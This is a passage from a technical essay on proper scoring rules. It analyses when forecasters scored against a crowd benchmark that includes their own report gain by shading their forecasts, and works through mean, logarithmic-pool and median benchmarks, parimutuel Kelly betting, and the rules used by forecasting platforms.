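To test whether people would do this, Peker recruited 321 participants online. Each saw ten sample flips shared with everyone and ten that no one else saw. Some received a bonus for their own accuracy. The others received a bonus for the accuracy of a crowd of 5, 10 or 30, whose other members were all computer agents that used only the shared flips. Compared with participants paid for their own accuracy, this second group moved their predictions away from the shared evidence by an average of 4.5 points in crowds of 5, 6.5 points in crowds of 10 and 3.8 points in crowds of 30. The differences between crowd sizes were not statistically significant,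 and most participants who exaggerated did so by less than the optimal amount.

So people do respond to an incentive to move an average, and in the predicted direction. But the experiment made the incentive unusually easy to see, since participants knew what rule the computer agents followed. The best response also often required a very large adjustment, sometimes past the end of the scale. The experiment doesn't show whether people would find the much smaller adjustments that are optimal under a relative score.

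In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) trained groups of neural networks on a mixture of the two rewards, using a weighted sum of the networks' average individual error and the error of their combined prediction. The networks' disagreement stayed fairly low for most weightings and rose sharply as the weight on individual error approached zero. Their predictions drifted in opposite directions, and their errors cancelled in the average. When only the combined error counted, correcting each network's constant bias typically removed about half of the disagreement.

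The formula for d suggests a reason. With w = 0.1 and equal coefficients, the best misreport is about 9% of the gap, but with α = 0 it is nine times the gap. When α = 0, different sets of reports with the same average earn the same reward, so nothing determines what any one member should report. Peker's theory likewise has infinitely many equilibria.

This drift reduced accuracy. Jeffares and colleagues tested five networks of one standard design on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. Training the networks on the combined error alone gave 62.7% accuracy, while training them separately and then averaging them gave 68.1%.

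### Whether the collaborative rule is "proper"

Sempere and Lawsen call their rule a "proper collaborative scoring rule" and leave the proof to the reader. Whether they are right depends on what "proper" means and on whether the aggregate includes the forecaster's own report.

When the reward also depends on other people's reports, the term that corresponds to "proper" in its usual sense is "incentive-compatible". *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) defines this as all players maximising their expected net payout by predicting their true beliefs. A stronger version requires honesty to be best regardless of what others report. The collaborative rule fails this stronger test when the aggregate includes the forecaster's own report, because the best report equals the belief only when m = p. In the example above, the best report is 83.6%.

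Sempere and Lawsen instead call a collaborative rule proper if a user gets the highest expected reward by maximising "both their own score and the aggregate score". If this only means that improving either score increases the reward when the other stays the same, the rule qualifies because α and β are positive, but meeting this definition doesn't make honesty optimal.

If a single report must achieve the best possible value of both scores, the rule fails whenever the forecaster disagrees with the others. In the crowd of ten, the forecaster's own expected error is lowest when they report 80%. The average's expected error is lowest when they report 100%, because the average would match their belief only if they could report 440%.

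The simplest fix is a leave-one-out aggregate, which excludes the forecaster's own report and makes honesty optimal again. The rule can still encourage collaboration, because forecasters can earn more by sharing evidence that improves the others' forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen add that this incentive exists only if the organiser pays S directly, and disappears if S determines each person's share of a fixed prize.

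The relative score and the collaborative rule both use squared error, which is proper, but a score built from a proper score isn't necessarily proper itself. Cleaning the Glass says it uses the Brier score partly because it is proper, and tells users that they can't do better than predict 70% for an event that would truly happen 70% of the time. It then subtracts each user's Brier score from that of a crowd median that includes the user's own forecast, and that difference isn't necessarily proper.

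## Logarithmic scores and the general condition

The logarithmic score, unlike squared error, penalises a given misreport more heavily near the ends of the scale. The best amount of shading therefore depends on where the forecaster's belief and the crowd's forecast lie on the scale, as well as on the gap between them. In one case below, a forecaster who contributes only 1% of the benchmark and believes the probability is 30% does best by reporting about 15%.

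One condition covers both scores. It applies to any smooth proper score and any benchmark that moves smoothly with the report:

p − r = c′(r) × [H(c)/H(r)] × (p − c).

Here c′(r) is how far the benchmark moves for each point the report moves. H is the curvature of an honest forecaster's expected score.

### Deriving the condition

Let G(x) be the score that a forecaster expects if they believe x and report x. For squared error with a minus sign in front, G(x) = −x(1 − x). For the logarithmic score, G(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x). Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, use a representation due to Savage that recovers the whole score from this one curve. Someone who believes p and reports x expects

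G(x) + G′(x)(p − x).

This is the height at p of the tangent to G at x. Since G curves upwards, every tangent lies below the curve except where it touches it, so the forecaster does best with the tangent at p.

The slope of the expression with respect to x is H(x)(p − x), where H is the second derivative of G. The expected relative score is the expression at x = r minus the expression at x = c. Raising the report changes the first part directly and the second part through c, so the slope is zero when

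H(r)(p − r) = c′(r) H(c)(p − c).

Dividing by H(r) gives the condition.

The factor p − c is the benchmark's distance from the forecaster's belief. If it is zero, a small movement of the benchmark does not change its expected score. The factor c′(r) is the forecaster's influence on the benchmark, which is zero for a leave-one-out benchmark. The ratio H(c)/H(r) compares the score's sensitivity to small movements around the benchmark with its sensitivity around the report. When the ratio is large, the forecaster can lower the benchmark's expected score a lot while lowering their own only a little.

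The report's effective weight, k, is the product c′(r) × H(c)/H(r). The condition then becomes r = (1 − k)p + kc, so the best report is a weighted average of the belief and the benchmark. For squared error, H is 2 everywhere, so the ratio H(c)/H(r) is 1. With a linear pool, k is then w, which gives the formula derived earlier.

### A logarithmic score with a linear pool

For the logarithmic score, H(x) = 1/(x(1 − x)), which is 4 at 50% and about 51 at 2%. With a linear pool, setting the slope of the expected relative score to zero gives

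p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = w[p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c)].

Collecting the terms in p on the left and those in 1 − p on the right gives

p(1/r − w/c) = (1 − p)(1/(1 − r) − w/(1 − c)).

Since c − wr = (1 − w)m, the first bracket equals (1 − w)m/(rc). In the same way, the second equals (1 − w)(1 − m)/((1 − r)(1 − c)). The factor 1 − w cancels, and what remains is a statement about odds:

[r/(1 − r)] × [c/(1 − c)] = [p/(1 − p)] × [m/(1 − m)].

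Taking logarithms, and writing logit(x) for the log-odds of x, gives

logit(r) + logit(c) = logit(p) + logit(m).

Rearranging gives logit(p) − logit(r) = logit(c) − logit(m). In log-odds, the forecaster should shade their report by exactly as much as it moves the benchmark away from the others' aggregate.

Exactly one report satisfies this condition when p and m are neither 0 nor 1 and w is below 1. Both terms on the left increase with r, and their sum runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so it equals the right-hand side exactly once. The expected relative score rises up to that point and falls after it. If p is above m, the left-hand side is too small at r = m and too large at r = p, so the best report lies between m and p. If p is below m, the inequalities reverse and the best report still lies between them.

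For Ada, the right-hand side of the odds equation is 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, and the benchmark is 0.2 + r/2. Multiplying out gives 2.5r² − 11r + 6.4 = 0, whose only root below 1 is 0.690. Reporting 69.0% makes the benchmark 54.5% and gives Ada an expected relative score of 0.112, compared with 0.092 if she reports 80%.

The table below shows the best reports in larger crowds when the forecaster still believes 80% and the others are at 40%. The last column is for a case worked out later.

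| Crowd size n | Squared error, linear pool | Logarithmic score, linear pool | Logarithmic score, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 69.0% | 66.8% |
| 10 | 76.4% | 77.4% | 76.4% |
| 100 | 79.6% | 79.7% | 79.6% |

The choice of score makes little difference here. Ada shades her report slightly less under the logarithmic score with a linear pool, because the benchmark is nearer than her report to the middle of the scale, where the logarithmic score is less sensitive.

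### When a small weight still causes a large shift

Now suppose the crowd is close to certain. A forecaster with a weight of 1% believes 30%, and everyone else averages 2%. The best report is 29.7% under squared error and about 27.5% under the logarithmic score, which is roughly nine times as far from the forecaster's belief.

An honest report would raise the benchmark from 2% to 2.28%. That change is trivial under squared error, but the change in a logarithmic score depends on the proportional increase in the probability of "yes", which is 14% here. If the event happens, which the forecaster thinks is 30% likely, the benchmark's score improves by ln 1.14, or 0.13. In the condition, c′(r) is only 0.01, but the curvature ratio at the best report is about 9, so the effective weight is about 9%.

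The relevant quantity is therefore the report's share of the probability that the pool gives to each outcome. Let a = wr/c be its share of the pool's probability for "yes", and b = w(1 − r)/(1 − c) its share for "no". The condition can be rewritten as

odds of the best report = odds of the belief × (1 − a)/(1 − b).

In the example, the forecaster supplies about 12% of the pool's "yes" probability but only 0.7% of its "no" probability. If both shares are small, the adjustment is small. A small w doesn't ensure that both shares are small, because a can be large when the others give "yes" almost no chance.

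In the extreme case, everyone else reports 0%. The benchmark's entire probability for "yes" then comes from the forecaster, so c = wr. If the event happens, the forecaster beats the benchmark by ln(1/w), whether they reported 30% or 1%. A lower report doesn't change that margin, and it improves their relative score if the event doesn't happen, so their best report is the lowest positive number the platform accepts.

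Platforms can limit how extreme the others' forecasts get. Metaculus, for example, accepts forecasts on yes/no questions only between 0.1% and 99.9%. Such limits would still allow large shifts if a platform used a linear pool that included the forecaster's own forecast. The following table is for a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% and has a weight of 1% in the pool.

| Others' aggregate | Report's share of the pool's "yes" probability | Best report, logarithmic score | Best report, squared error |
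|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 29.5% | 29.8% |
| 2% | 12% | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 14.8% | 29.7% |

With the others at 0.1%, even a forecaster in a crowd of a thousand should report about 25.5%.

The effect is lopsided. If the forecaster believes 2% and the crowd says 30%, the gap is the same size as in the table's second row, but the best report is 2.03%, a shift of 0.03 points and about a tenth of the shift under squared error. The logarithmic score is relatively insensitive to changes in the benchmark here, but it heavily penalises any misreport near 2%. So under this combination of score and pool, forecasters who disagree with a confident crowd are the ones with a strong reason to shade their reports, and they are also the ones whose honest opinions the organiser would most like to see.

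A large shift in the report can bring only a small gain. With the others at 2%, an honest forecaster expects a relative score of 0.540, and reporting 27.5% raises it to only 0.541. With the others at 0.1%, the best report raises the expected score from 1.05 to 1.12.

### Pools that match the score

The problem with extreme crowds goes away if the organiser keeps the logarithmic score but switches to a logarithmic pool, which averages log-odds. A small change in the report moves its log-odds by 1/(r(1 − r)) times as much. The pool passes on a fraction w of that movement, and converting back to a probability multiplies it by c(1 − c). Therefore

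c′(r) = w × c(1 − c)/(r(1 − r)).

This fraction is exactly the inverse of H(c)/H(r), so the two cancel. The effective weight is w everywhere on the scale, and the best report is

r* = (1 − w)p + wc(r*).

The benchmark on the right-hand side depends on the report, so there is no simple closed formula for r. One can instead start from r = p, calculate c, substitute it into the right-hand side to get a new r, and repeat. Ada's report settles at 66.8%, with a benchmark of 53.7%.

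The shift is w times the distance between the belief and the benchmark. Because the benchmark lies between the others' aggregate and the belief, the shift can't exceed w times the gap between those two, and so can't exceed w. A forecaster with a weight of 1% should never shift their report by more than one percentage point. If they believe 30%, they should report 29.7% whether the others say 2% or 0.1%.

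Squared error with a linear pool has the same property, and Neyman and Roughgarden's work explains why. For any proper score, take the difference between what a forecaster scores if the event happens and what they score if it doesn't. They call this the forecaster's "exposure", and it equals G′(x). For squared error it is 2x − 1, a straight line in the probability. For the logarithmic score it is the log-odds. Neyman and Roughgarden define quasi-arithmetic pooling as the method that averages exposures:

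G′(c) = wG′(r) + (1 − w)G′(m).

For squared error this is the linear pool, and for the logarithmic score it is the logarithmic pool. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously noticed that the two best-known scores correspond to the two best-known pools.

The general condition follows from the definition in their paper, although the paper isn't about forecasters who are scored against a pool containing their own report. Differentiating both sides of the definition with respect to r gives H(c)c′(r) = wH(r), so the effective weight is w for every matched pair of score and pool, and the first-order condition is always r = (1 − w)p + wc. For squared error, substituting c = wr + (1 − w)m gives r(1 − w²) = (1 − w)(p + wm), and dividing by 1 − w² recovers r* = (p + wm)/(1 + w).

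This rule can be read as a comparison of two bets. Raising a report slightly is like buying a small bet on "yes" at a price equal to the report, r. A forecaster who believes p expects a profit of p − r on each unit. For each of these units, the benchmark in a matched pool gains w units at a price of c, each with an expected profit of p − c. The forecaster should stop raising the report when the two expected profits are equal, so that p − r = w(p − c). In an unmatched pool, the benchmark gains k units instead of w, and k can be much larger.

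Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that a matched pool's score exceeds the weighted average of its members' scores by the same amount whatever the outcome. This amount is the penalty for disagreement derived earlier, V for squared error and −ln Z for the logarithmic score. If Ada and Ben report 80% and 40%, the logarithmic pool's score exceeds their average logarithmic score by 0.092 whether the bill passes or fails. With an unmatched pool, the penalty also depends on the outcome. The linear pool's logarithmic score exceeds their average by 0.059 if the bill passes and by 0.144 if it fails.

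For yes/no questions, a matched pool exists for every continuous proper score. With more than two possible answers, one may not exist, though it does for squared error and the logarithmic score. Where a matched pool exists, the same condition applies to each answer separately. The best probability to report for an answer is (1 − w) times the forecaster's belief plus w times the pool's probability.

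An organiser won't necessarily choose a score and a pooling method that match. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which restates the correspondence between them, says that both scores are very widely used but that linear pooling is far more common than logarithmic pooling. Anyone who pairs the logarithmic score with a simple average of probabilities has the unmatched combination, in which extreme crowds matter.

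### Shading as a bettor's allowance for moving the odds

Racetrack bettors have long faced the same problem. In parimutuel betting, all the stakes go into one pot, and those who backed the winner share it in proportion to their stakes. A large bet on a horse therefore lowers the payout per dollar on that horse.

Suppose Ada and Ben each have $100 and must stake all of it. Ada puts $80 on the bill passing and $20 on it failing. Ben puts $40 on it passing and $60 on it failing. Of the $200 staked, $120 is on the bill passing, so the odds imply a probability of 60%, which is the linear pool of their two splits. If the bill passes, Ada collects 80/120 of the pot, or $133. Her wealth is multiplied by 0.8/0.6, which is her probability divided by the pool's. If it fails, her wealth is multiplied by 0.2/0.4, leaving her with $50.

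A bettor who puts a fraction r of their money on "yes" multiplies their wealth by r/c if the event happens and by (1 − r)/(1 − c) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiple is ln r − ln c in the first case and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − c) in the second. This is the logarithmic score of r relative to that of a linear pool c in which each person's weight is their share of the total wealth. On any single question, a forecaster maximising the expected relative score therefore faces the same problem as a bettor maximising the expected growth rate of their wealth.

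Kelly betting means maximising expected logarithmic growth. Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, cite the standard result that a Kelly bettor should divide their money in proportion to their beliefs. This result takes the odds as given. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, explicitly assume that bettors are "price takers" who ignore their own effect on prices, and prove that the market price is then the wealth-weighted average of everyone's beliefs. The rule for logarithmic returns in *Optimal Allocation of Resources in a Pari-Mutuel Setting* is likewise meant for people whose bets are small relative to the public's total.

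Ada's bets are large enough to move the odds. If she allows for this, she should put $69 on "yes" and $31 on "no". She then ends up with about $127 if the bill passes and $68 if it fails. Compared with the honest split, she gives up about $7 in the likely case and gains $18 in the unlikely one, because she no longer pushes the odds so far against herself. The shares a and b from the extreme-crowd example are here the bettor's shares of all the money on "yes" and on "no". Someone with 1% of the money in a pool can still hold most of the bets on a horse that few others back.

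Ada's payoffs stay the same if she can keep some of her money in cash. If she bets $31.87 on "yes" and keeps the rest, while Ben still stakes everything, she still ends up with $127 or $68. In a parimutuel pool with no fee, bets on both sides partly cancel out, so every combination of bets is equivalent to some one-sided bet plus cash. For a yes/no event, the best bet therefore comes from a quadratic equation, even for a bettor who can move the odds. By contrast, *Kelly Criterion revisited* (Piotrowski and Schroeder, 2008) derived polynomials of degree five and suggested that no formula for a big gambler's best strategy exists. The difficulty seems to come from the paper's setup, which keeps only first-order effects and holds the size of the bet relative to the pool fixed while the gambler chooses stakes.

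Many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of the full Kelly amount, either to reduce risk or because they don't fully trust their own probabilities. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as full Kelly betting with a belief equal to λp plus (1 − λ) times the market price. The best report against a self-inclusive pool has the same form, (1 − k)p + kc, with λ = 1 − k. Ada's 69% corresponds to a λ of about 0.57. An observer who saw only her bets couldn't tell whether she was allowing for her effect on the odds or partly deferring to Ben.

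Work on how a bettor should account for their own effect on the odds predates this literature on prediction markets. *Optimal Horse Race Bets* (Isaacs 2008, a reprint of a 1953 paper) considers a bettor who knows each horse's chance of winning and wants to maximize expected profit. *Efficiency Of Racetrack Betting Markets* (Tuica 2021) works through the solution, which is to raise the total staked on each horse the bettor backs to λ√(ps). Here p is the horse's chance of winning, s is the amount the public has bet on it, and λ is a constant that depends on the whole race and the track's fee.

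With Ben's $40 on "yes" and $60 on "no", and no fee, the formula gives a bet of $58 on "yes" for a bettor who believes 80%. The final odds then imply 62%, which in log-odds is exactly halfway between the bettor's 80% and Ben's 40%. The same halfway result holds for any two-outcome race without a fee. A bettor who kept betting until the odds implied 80% would have to stake $200 in total and would expect no profit.

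A forecaster with a logarithmic score also behaves like Isaacs' bettor as w approaches 1. The report and the benchmark converge, so the equation logit(r) + logit(c) = logit(p) + logit(m) puts the log-odds of both halfway between logit(p) and logit(m). This happens because any bet against the others is tiny relative to the wealth of a bettor who owns nearly all the money, so that bettor cares only about expected profit. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) lists the market power of informed bettors among the main explanations for a well-known racetrack pattern, in which the odds understate the chances of favourites and overstate those of outsiders. Informed bettors who stop early to protect their own payouts would leave favourites underbacked.

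The same incentive arises when organisers turn a betting pool into a scoring rule. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* modifies Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive score so that forecasters are in effect Kelly bettors in a closed pool. Unlike the original, the modified score is not proper, although "near honesty" is an equilibrium under conditions the paper describes as realistic. Lambert and colleagues also note that Johnstone's version of the score isn't truthful.

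Freeman and Pennock study a related mechanism in which a proxy places each person's bets according to the probability they report. In one example, three people each have $1 to bet and believe 40%, 66.7% and 80%. If all three report honestly, the price of a $1 bet on "yes" is 66.7 cents, and the middle person expects no profit. By reporting 60% instead, the middle person lowers the price to 60 cents and expects to make about 5.6 cents. Freeman and Pennock prove that such opportunities vanish as the number of bettors grows. Judging by the table for extreme crowds, the number of people needed under a logarithmic score can be large when nearly everyone agrees that an outcome is very unlikely.

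Shading also gives up honest reporting's guarantee of a nonnegative expected relative score, whatever the others report. In *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game*, Drokin and Zhitlukhin (2019) study investors who compete for payoffs at prices that depend on everyone's bets. They prove that exactly one strategy keeps the expected logarithm of an investor's share of total wealth from falling, whatever the other investors do. In a yes/no pool where nobody can hold cash, that strategy is to divide one's money according to the true probabilities. A shaded bet does better against the crowd it was designed for but can do worse against another. If Ada reports 69% because she expects Ben to say 40%, and he says 80% instead, her expected relative score is −0.022. If she had reported her belief of 80%, her expected score would have been zero against that forecast and positive against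 any other.

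## Benchmarks based on a median

Most forecasters could change their report by several points without moving a median benchmark, whereas any change moves a linear or logarithmic pool. A few forecasters near the middle have a great deal of influence, and their best report depends on whether the number of forecasts is odd or even.

The results below follow from the definition of the median and don't come from a published source. They assume that the forecaster's belief stays fixed whatever the others report.

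### An odd number of forecasts

If the total number of forecasts is odd, the number of other people's forecasts is even. Let a and b be the middle two of the others' forecasts, with a the lower. The benchmark c, the median of all the forecasts, is a if the forecaster's report r is below a, b if r is above b, and r itself if r is between them. We call the range from a to b the window.

Suppose Ada is forecasting alongside four people who report 30%, 40%, 70% and 80%. Her window runs from 40% to 70%. The table shows her expected relative score under squared error for two beliefs.

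| Ada's report | Median | Expected relative score if she believes 60% | Expected relative score if she believes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| 45% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 70% | −0.08 | 0 |

Honesty is optimal in both columns, and this is true in general. The proof uses the fact that, under a strictly proper score for yes/no events, the expected score gets worse as the report moves away from the belief in either direction.

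Suppose first that the belief lies inside the window. Any report inside the window equals the benchmark, so the relative score is zero whatever the outcome. If the report is outside the window, the benchmark equals the window's nearest edge, which is closer to the belief than the report is. The benchmark then has the better expected score, so the expected relative score is negative. The honest report therefore achieves the highest possible expected relative score, which is zero.

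Now suppose the belief is above b. If the forecaster reports it honestly, the benchmark is b and the expected relative score is positive. Any other report above b leaves the benchmark at b but has a worse expected score. A report inside the window has a relative score of zero, and a report below the window has a negative expected relative score. The honest report is therefore strictly best, and the same argument works in reverse for a belief below a.

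The forecaster doesn't need to know where the window is, because honesty is optimal for every possible window.

### No reward for accuracy inside the window

When Ada believes the probability is 60%, reporting 60% is optimal, but so is every other report from 40% to 70%. Any report in that range gives her a score of zero, whether or not the event happens.

In the earlier tournament example from Metaculus, forecaster C scored zero on the second day because C's own 25% was the median. The other two forecasts were 10% and 90%, so C would also have scored zero with any other report between them.

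This is awkward for the organiser because a forecaster inside the window sets the crowd forecast. Ada could move the median anywhere between 40% and 70% without lowering her own score. She might do this out of carelessness or to influence people who read the crowd forecast.

She also has little reason to do research. Suppose she believes 60%, but a day's reading would change her belief to either 40% or 80% with equal probability. The reading would lower her expected squared error by 0.04 and raise her expected score relative to a leave-one-out median, which is 55% here, by the same amount. Relative to a median that includes her own report, she would gain 0.01 if her belief rose to 80% and nothing if it fell to 40%, for an average of 0.005. Including her own report therefore removes seven eighths of her incentive to do the reading.

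Some of the incentive to report honestly returns when a forecaster doesn't know the others' forecasts. A misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score unless the window contains both the report and the belief. If Ada believes the probability is 60% and thinks the window might be 55% to 65%, she has a reason not to report 45%.

### An even number of forecasts

With an even number of forecasts, the median is the midpoint of the middle two. In an example from the Metaculus FAQ, forecasts of 80% and 60% give a Community Prediction of 70%. With only two forecasts, the median equals the mean. So if Ada and Ben are the only forecasters, Ada's best report against the median is 66.7%, as derived earlier for the mean.

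In larger crowds, let a, b and d be the middle three of the others' forecasts, in increasing order, so that b is the others' median. If the report lies between a and d, the middle two forecasts are the report and b, so the benchmark is

c = (r + b)/2.

Below a, the benchmark stays at (a + b)/2, and above d it stays at (b + d)/2.

Inside this window, the median is a linear pool in which the report has a weight of one half and b takes the place of the others' aggregate. Putting w = ½ and m = b into the earlier formula for squared error gives

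r* = (2p + b)/3.

The forecaster's best report, r*, is a third of the way from their belief, p, to the others' median, b. If p is inside the window where the report moves the benchmark, r* is too, because it lies between p and b. Reporting outside the window would not help, since the benchmark would stop moving while the forecaster's own expected error kept growing.

Suppose the others' middle three forecasts are 50%, 60% and 70%, and the forecaster believes 52%. The best report is (2 × 52% + 60%)/3, or about 54.7%. Compared with reporting 52%, this raises the median from 56% to 57.3% and the expected relative score from 0.0016 to 0.0021. In general, if p is the forecaster's belief and b is the median of the others' forecasts, the gain over honest reporting is (b − p)²/12 when p lies between the forecasts on either side of b.

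The logarithmic score also gives 54.7% in this example, but the best reports under the two scores can differ a lot near 0% or 100%. If the middle three of the others' forecasts are 1%, 2% and 30% and the forecaster believes 25%, the best report is 17.3% under squared error and 9.8% under the logarithmic score.

### Beliefs just outside the window

A forecaster whose belief is slightly below a might also do better by reporting something inside the window. Under squared error, suppose the belief is a − δ, and let h = b − a. An honest report leaves the benchmark at the midpoint of a and b, which is δ + h/2 from the belief, so the expected relative score is (δ + h/2)². The best report inside the window is again (2p + b)/3, provided that this is at least a, and its expected relative score is (h + δ)²/3. Taking square roots, the second is larger when

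(h + δ)/√3 > δ + h/2,

which simplifies to δ < h(√3 − 1)/4, or about 0.18h.

With a at 50% and b at 60%, a forecaster whose belief is between about 48.2% and 50% should therefore report a number inside the window. Someone who believes 49% does best by reporting 52.7%, which raises their expected relative score from 0.0036 to 0.0040. Someone who believes 48% should report 48%.

As the belief rises past the threshold of 48.2%, the best report jumps from 48.2% to 52.1%, so a forecaster who knew the others' reports would never choose a number in between. Entering the window only slightly would barely move the benchmark, so a forecaster who enters it at all should go well inside. The same applies in reverse to beliefs slightly above d.

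### How this compares with a mean

When the benchmark is a mean, every forecaster who disagrees with the others has some reason to shade their forecast. When it is a median and the number of forecasts is even, usually only the two forecasters in the middle have that incentive. The table shows the best report for each of four forecasters under squared error if the other three are honest.

| Belief | Best report against the median | Best report against the mean |
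|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.1% |
| 52% | 54.7% | 53.6% |
| 60% | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 66.8% |

When the benchmark is the mean, the person at 70% has reason to adjust their forecast the most, because they disagree most with the rest. When it is the median, that person does best by reporting their true belief, and the two people whose forecasts determine the median have reason to adjust the most.

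The window usually narrows as the crowd grows. If n forecasts are spread evenly over a 40-point range, neighbouring forecasts are about 40/n points apart. The best shift is at most 0.39 times the distance from a to b (or from b to d), or about 1.6 points in a crowd of ten and 0.16 points in a crowd of a hundred. The largest possible gain falls like 1/n², as it does with a mean. Only about two of the n forecasters can make this gain, so the average gain across the crowd falls roughly like 1/n³.

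If many people choose the same round number, the window can disappear. For example, when a, b and d are all 60%, no single report can move the median.

A divided crowd is the exception. Suppose that 51 people believe 20% and 51 believe 80%. For someone who believes 80%, the others' middle three forecasts are 20%, 20% and 80%, so the best report is 60%. Reporting 60% instead of 80% lowers the median from 50% to 40% and raises the expected relative score from 0.09 to 0.12. All 102 people have the same incentive to shade by 20 points if the others are honest. If the benchmark were a mean, each should shade by only 0.3 points.

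Nobody would gain by shading if just one more person joined the 20% group, making the total number of forecasters odd. But each of the 52 people in that group could then report anything from 20% to 80% and still get a relative score of zero.

### Weighted medians

Some organisers give certain forecasts more weight. To find the weighted median, they sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and add up the weights in that order. The median is the first forecast at which the running total reaches half of all the weight.

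A forecaster with a share w of the total weight sets the median whenever the people below them and the people above them each hold less than half of the total. This happens when their forecast lies between the quantiles (½ − w)/(1 − w) and ½/(1 − w) of the others' forecasts, weighted in the same way. With a weight of 10%, the range is from the 44th to the 56th percentile, and with 30%, it is from the 29th to the 71st. A forecaster with more than half of the weight always sets the median.

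A larger weight therefore widens the window, but the argument is otherwise the same as for an odd number of forecasts. Honesty is still optimal, and reports inside the window still score zero. If Ada has two fifths of the weight and the other four people share the rest equally, her window grows from 40%–70% to 30%–80%. Some organisers might give more weight to the best forecasters, or to the most recent forecasts, as Metaculus does for its Community Prediction. If they also used the weighted median as a benchmark, they would weaken the incentives of the people they rely on most.

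The incentive to shade a forecast returns if the running total of the weights reaches exactly half at one of the forecasts and the organiser takes the midpoint between that forecast and the next. The total rarely reaches exactly half when the weights are unequal. Software that always interpolates between neighbouring forecasts can create a similar incentive more often.

### The score of the median and the median of the scores

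An organiser can also score every forecast and use the median score as the benchmark. For yes/no events, this often gives the same number as scoring the median forecast. A higher forecast always has a lower error if the event happens and a higher error if it doesn't, so sorting people by error gives the same order as sorting them by forecast, or the reverse. With an odd number of forecasts, the same person is in the middle either way, so the two benchmarks are identical.

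With an even number of forecasts, the median of the scores is the average squared error of the middle two forecasts, whereas the score of the median is the squared error of their midpoint. The median of the scores is larger by a quarter of the squared distance between the two forecasts, which is 0.0016 for forecasts of 52% and 60%.

This small difference removes the incentive to shade. When the report is between a and d, the middle two errors are the forecaster's own and that of b, so the relative score is

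½(error of b + own error) − own error = ½(error of b − own error).

The forecaster can't affect the error of b, so an honest report is strictly better than any other report inside the window. Reporting outside the window doesn't help a forecaster whose belief is inside it. If the belief is outside the window, any misreport increases the forecaster's own expected error and increases the benchmark's by at most half as much, so honesty is still strictly best. In the example with a belief of 52%, the expected relative score is now 0.0032 for the honest report and 0.0028 for a report of 54.7%.

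Forecasters also have an incentive inside the window where they previously had none, although it is only half as strong as normal. For yes/no questions with an even number of forecasts, the median of the scores is therefore better than the score of the median in both respects.

The earlier proof for an average of scores required the forecaster's own score to have a fixed weight. In a median of scores, its weight can be zero, one half or one. Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest about yes/no events because the same people have the middle scores whether or not the event happens, so the weight doesn't depend on the outcome.

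With three or more possible outcomes, different people can give the median forecast for different outcomes, and a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose Ada and two others forecast which of three candidates, A, B or C, will win an election. One of the others reports 50% for A and 50% for B, and the other 50% for A and 50% for C. Ada believes A has a 50% chance and B and C have 25% each. The organiser adds up the squared errors on all three candidates.

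| Winner | The others' errors | Ada's error if honest | Her relative score | Ada's error if she reports 80%, 10%, 10% | Her relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 1.46 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 1.46 | 0 |

Ada raises her expected relative score from 0.0625 to 0.22 by exaggerating her confidence in A. If A wins, the benchmark is fixed at 0.5, so every reduction in her own error raises her relative score. If B or C wins, her own error is the median, so increasing it doesn't lower her relative score until it reaches 1.5. A larger crowd wouldn't necessarily remove this incentive, because the numbers are the same if a hundred others split evenly between the two forecasts.

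### What three platforms used

Cleaning the Glass uses the score of the median forecast as its benchmark, includes the user's own forecast in that median, and recalculates the benchmark for every hour a question was open. Users should therefore have an incentive to forecast honestly when the number of predictions is odd. When it is even, those near the middle have an incentive to shade their forecasts, assuming the site takes the midpoint of the middle two.

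Each new user switches the number of forecasts between odd and even, which can change the best report for someone who doesn't update their forecast. Suppose that a user believes 52% and the other three are at 50%, 60% and 70%. If nobody else joins, the user's best report is 54.7%. If a fifth user joins at 65% halfway through the question's life, the median is then 60% for any report the first user makes below that, so shading no longer helps. The best single report for the whole period falls to about 53.1%. If the fifth user joins at 40% instead, any report the first user makes between 50% and 60% is then the median itself and scores zero, so 54.7% is still best.

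The gain from shading is small. The site awards 10 points a day for each unit of difference in Brier score. In the four-person example, shading gains about half a point over 100 days, or about one point if the site's Brier score adds the errors on "yes" and "no".

Good Judgment Open appears to have compared each forecaster's score with the median of everyone's scores. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, give the formula for its Accuracy Score, which comes from Cultivate Labs, the company that makes the platform's software. For each day, the formula takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the median Brier score of everyone with a forecast on the question, including the forecaster. Lower scores are better.

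The worked example from Schuler and colleagues confirms that the benchmark is the median of the forecasters' scores, including the forecaster's own. On the first day, two people forecast 75% and 25% for an event that later happens. Their Brier scores, which add the errors on both answers, are 0.125 and 1.125, so the median is 0.625. On the second day, two more people join with the same pair of forecasts, and the median stays at 0.625. The first forecaster gets an Accuracy Score of 0.125 − 0.625 = −0.5. It would have been −0.375 if the benchmark were the score of the median forecast of 50%, and −1 if the benchmark left out the forecaster's own score.

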